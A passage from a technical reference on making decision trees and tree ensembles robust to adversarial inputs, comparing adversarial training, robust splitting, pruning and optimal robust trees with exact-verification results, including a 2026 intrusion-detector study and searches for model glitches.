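Adversarial training attacks each training point once, adds the adversarial inputs that lie within 0.3 to the training set, and trains the tree again.

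Robust splitting, from Chen and colleagues, changes how a tree chooses its thresholds. It scores each candidate threshold as if an attacker had moved the points within ε of it to whichever side makes the score worst. In their example with ten training points, one split classifies eight correctly, but every point is within ε of the threshold, so an attacker can make all ten wrong. Robust splitting prefers a second split that classifies seven correctly with or without an attack.

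Adversarial pruning removes data before training and leaves the training method unchanged. If two points with different labels are less than 2r apart, no model can classify both correctly with a radius of at least r. Pruning removes as few training points as possible so that no such pair remains. This is equivalent to drawing a graph with a node for each point and an edge between each conflicting pair, then finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. A standard matching algorithm finds this set quickly when there are two classes. The problem is NP-hard with three or more, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary. Yang and colleagues used r = 0.3.

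For each defence, the table gives the average exact L∞ radius as a multiple of the ordinary tree's. The heuristic column uses the smaller of the average distances found by two attacks, a black-box attack and an older attack for trees.

| Dataset | Exact radius, ordinary tree | Best heuristic | Adversarial training | Robust splitting | Pruning | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
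| Australian credit | 0.070 | 0.139 | 2.36 | 5.86 | 2.37 | 0.855 | 0.835 |
| Breast cancer | 0.255 | 0.334 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.930 | 0.965 |
| Covtype | 0.051 | 0.083 | 1.47 | 2.73 | 4.51 | 0.715 | 0.680 |
| Diabetes | 0.085 | 0.133 | 0.93 | 1.53 | 2.22 | 0.715 | 0.670 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or shirt | 0.079 | 0.134 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.57 | 0.805 | 0.770 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dress or sandal | 0.115 | 0.185 | 0.97 | 3.03 | 2.06 | 0.995 | 0.940 |
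| Fourclass | 0.137 | 0.197 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 3.04 | 0.900 | 0.680 |
| Half-moon | 0.085 | 0.098 | 1.54 | 1.98 | 2.58 | 0.950 | 0.670 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 0.123 | 0.171 | 1.11 | 3.97 | 1.32 | 0.975 | 0.955 |

The better heuristic overestimated the average radius by 15% to 99%. The largest overestimate was on the Australian credit data, where the two heuristics gave 0.139 and 0.140 and the true average was 0.070.

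Pruning produced the largest radii on six datasets and robust splitting on the other three. The paper's claim that adversarial training usually makes classifiers less robust holds for its nearest-neighbour classifiers, but adversarial training increased the radius of single trees on six of the nine datasets.

Pruning reduced accuracy sharply on the two-dimensional toy datasets, Fourclass and Half-moon, to about two thirds. On Half-moon, the average radius rose 2.6-fold, but accuracy times radius rose only 1.8-fold. Yang and colleagues give no accuracies for trees with the other two defences, so it isn't clear which defence has the best trade-off between accuracy and radius.

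More pruning sometimes helped less. On the Australian credit data, removing six of the 490 training points (r = 0.1) raised the average radius from 0.070 to 0.194, while removing 32 (r = 0.3) raised it only to 0.166. Small changes to the training data can produce a very different tree, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Robust splitting in boosted trees

A boosting program evaluates many more thresholds, so Chen and colleagues use a rougher estimate of the worst case. They compute the score for four arrangements of the points within ε of the threshold: none moves, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides. They take the lowest score as the worst case.

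In their verification paper, Chen and colleagues measured the exact L∞ radii of models trained this way. The accuracies below come from the paper on robust training and are for models with the same numbers of trees.

| Dataset | ε in training | Radius, standard | Radius, robust | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.400 | 0.964 | 0.978 |
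| Diabetes | 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.112 | 0.773 | 0.786 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| Covtype | 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.877 | 0.847 |
| Webspam | 0.05 | 0.00076 | 0.015 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.264 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.091 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 0.0028 | 0.0084 | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.313 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

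On MNIST, robust training made the exact average radius 24 times as large without reducing accuracy. A heuristic attack on the same models gave averages of 0.070 and 0.367, which would suggest only a fivefold gain. The exact averages cover only 50 images per model, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

The benefit was much smaller on some tabular data. On ijcnn1, the radius grew by a fifth and accuracy fell by two percentage points. On HIGGS, the radius tripled but was still below 0.01, and accuracy fell by five points. Training against changes of size ε does not guarantee that a model will resist changes that large. The HIGGS model was trained with an ε of 0.05, about six times the average radius it achieved.

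Although the MNIST model's average is 0.264, the verifier could prove that the model withstands changes of 0.2 for only 78% of the test images. Its robust accuracy at 0.2 is therefore at least 78%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 98%.

Chen and colleagues designed robust splitting for L∞, but on the task of distinguishing 2s from 6s it helped in every norm they measured. The average radius rose from 0.721 to 1.843 in L1 and from 0.182 to 0.781 in L2. Adversarial boosting had reduced both. Two later approaches, described above, change the goal of training. Large-spread ensembles make exact checks fast, and cost-aware training gives each feature its own range.

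### Optimal robust trees and the limits of any defence

Robust splitting is greedy, meaning it chooses one split at a time and never revisits it. Greedy methods find no good first split on data with an exclusive-or pattern, where the label depends on two features jointly and neither is informative alone. ROCT, the method in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022), instead optimises all the splits of a tree together.

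Robust training normally contains two nested problems. The attacker looks for the worst change to each example, and the learner looks for the model that does best against those changes. For a single tree, the attacker can only choose among the leaves that an allowed change can reach. ROCT therefore counts a training example as an error if the box of allowed changes around it overlaps any leaf with the wrong label. Minimising these errors is then a single problem, which Vos and Verwer solve with a MILP or MaxSAT solver.

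The ROCT paper compared six versions of ROCT and two greedy methods on eight datasets, with three perturbation sizes each and 30 minutes of training. The best version, a MILP that starts from a greedy tree, had an average robust accuracy of 0.735 on test data. The other seven methods scored between 0.692 and 0.729. For most datasets, the solver could prove that its tree was optimal on the training data only up to depth 2. At the depths where such proofs exist, trees from the greedy method GROOT usually came within 5% of the optimum, and the worst reached about 87% of it. Greedy splitting therefore seems to lose little on shallow trees, but how much it loses on deeper trees is unknown.

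Vos and Verwer also compute a ceiling on the robust accuracy of any model, using the same graph of conflicting pairs as adversarial pruning. Every model must fail on at least one point of each pair. With two classes, the smallest possible number of failures equals the number of points that pruning removes. On the diabetes data, Yang and colleagues kept 379 of 568 training points at r = 0.3, so no model can have a robust accuracy above 67% on those 568 points at that distance. Always predicting the more common class already achieves about 65%. The pruned tree's accuracy of 0.670 is only about two percentage points higher, and comparing defences at such a distance has little value. Vos and Verwer therefore use the ceiling to choose perturbation sizes at which a good model can do better than a constant prediction.

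### Intrusion detectors in 2026

Zaro's November 2026 study found tree ensembles that were hard to attack. He trained a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of simulated network traffic, after removing duplicates and known labelling errors. Each model raises an alarm if its score exceeds a threshold, which he set so that about 1% of benign traffic triggers one.

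His attacker controls what its own machine sends, but not how the victim replies. It can therefore change 42 of the 82 features, such as packet sizes, packet counts and timing. Server responses, protocol fields and TCP control flags stay fixed. He put the features on a logarithmic scale, standardised them, and allowed each to move by up to ε. A typical feature can change by a factor of 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and by a factor of 5 at ε = 0.5. He considers ε = 0.5 a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

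For the exact check, he took up to 200 flows from each of six attack families in each of five runs with different random seeds. The MILP kept counts as whole numbers and kept each minimum, mean and maximum in order. If it had no solution, no permitted change could hide the flow. Together with the evasions the solver found, this puts the detection rate under an optimal attack between two bounds:

| Model | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
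|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% to 99.9% | 98.8% to 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

Some permitted changes are impossible in practice. In the study's heuristic attacks, between 74% and 93% of altered flows broke a formula linking features, such as bytes per second = total bytes / duration. The MILP's constraints did not include these formulas, so its certificates still hold. However, some of the evasions it found may not correspond to any real flow.

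Zaro then tested whether robust detectors also recognise new kinds of attack. He retrained each detector six times, leaving out one attack family each time, and measured how much of that family it detected:

| Family left out | Test flows per run | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Distributed DoS | 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% |
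| Brute-force login | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% |
| Average of the six | | 76.2% | 40.2% |

These results are consistent with the certificates, because a certificate covers only a small box around a flow from a known attack. Flows from a new family may lie far outside every such box, where the training data contained no attacks. Distributed DoS was probably easy to detect because its traffic resembles the ordinary DoS flows that remained in the training data.

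A buyer could not have used the robustness scores to choose between the ensembles. Both scored 99.7% under the strongest heuristic attack at ε = 0.2, but the forest detected almost twice as much of the unseen traffic. Detection also depended heavily on luck in sampling. The forest detected more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of the five runs and about a quarter in the other three. On a second dataset, with three runs, average detection rates for unseen families were higher, at 83.3% for the forest and 71.0% for XGBoost, but still far below the robustness scores of 99.8% and 99.1%.

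### Why these ensembles were robust and the earlier ones were not

The 2016 and 2026 results both come from exact solutions, so a weak attack can't explain the difference. In the digit experiments, the attacker could change every pixel, but Zaro's attacker could not change 40 of the 82 features. Zaro attributes the robustness to this restriction but has not tested that explanation. An easy test would be to let the solver change all 82 features. If the certified share then dropped sharply, the restriction would be responsible.

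The starting points probably differed too. His detectors separated known attacks from benign traffic almost perfectly, and the 1% false-alarm rate allowed a low threshold, so most attack flows may have started with scores far above it. He also counted only attacks that pass as benign, while Kantchelian and colleagues attacked images of both digits.

Distances are not comparable across these studies. An ε of 0.2 in the traffic study is a fifth of a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, whereas 0.064 in the digit study is a fraction of a pixel's full range. To interpret a radius, readers need to know its norm, its scaling and which features can change.

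Tree ensembles trained on network traffic are not always robust. In Rajhans and Khawarev's experiments, Square Attack reduced XGBoost's average accuracy to below 50% on all three traffic datasets.

### Searching beyond the test set

The radius at a test point gives no information about inputs outside the ball it certifies. For example, the model with three one-test trees from the start of this reference can have 100% robust accuracy at an L∞ distance of 0.1 if every test point lies near (0.2, 0.2) or (0.9, 0.9). Yet 24% of all possible inputs are within 0.1 of the decision boundary when both features range from 0 to 1.

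A search over all inputs must target a pattern that is suspicious in itself. A small radius is not suspicious, because every model that gives more than one answer has inputs right beside its boundary. For example, if a university admits students above a certain grade, two students with almost equal grades can correctly get different answers.

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such pattern. A glitch occurs when the output moves one way and then back as one feature rises over a short range and all others stay fixed. For example, a model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. The size of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps in output, divided by the distance between the outer inputs. In the earlier ensemble with a narrow region between 0.5 and 0.50005, the score jumps from −1 to +3 and back within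 little more than 0.00005, which gives a size of about 80,000.

Chandra and colleagues examined 2,200 test points for a published model trained on ijcnn1 to show why small radii alone are a poor signal. A small change could alter the decision at 258 of them. In 35 of those cases, the nearby training data contained both labels, so a boundary was expected there. In 137 it contained only one label, and in the other 86 there were too few nearby training points to judge.

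Finding a glitch is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. The search uses a MILP or SMT solver, much like an attack, but the solver finds all three inputs instead of starting from a given one. The researchers' tool, Vikriti, handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees and depth 8 within about an hour and a half, and found glitches in almost every model they tried. In a model that predicts breast cancer, the estimated risk dropped and rose again as a measure of cell deformity increased slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this made no medical sense. A search over all inputs can also return combinations of values that no real patient has, so glitches, like adversarial inputs, need to be checked against the limits of real data.

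The 2026 paper *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* studies a different property, sensitivity, in which chosen features may change by any amount while the others stay fixed. If the chosen features are protected attributes such as sex, the search becomes a fairness check like the one Veritas can run. If the solver proves that any two people who differ only in those attributes receive the same decision, the result holds for every possible applicant, including those unlike anyone in the test set. A model that never uses those attributes always passes, even if it uses proxies for them, such as occupation.

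Users can also certify a whole range of inputs directly, because the verifier of Chen and colleagues accepts any box. To do this, users extend the box by ε on every side and check that the decision is the same throughout. If it is, every input in the original box has an L∞ radius of at least ε, including inputs that nobody has collected. The check fails for any box that comes within ε of the decision boundary, so users may have to divide the range into smaller boxes and leave some uncertified.
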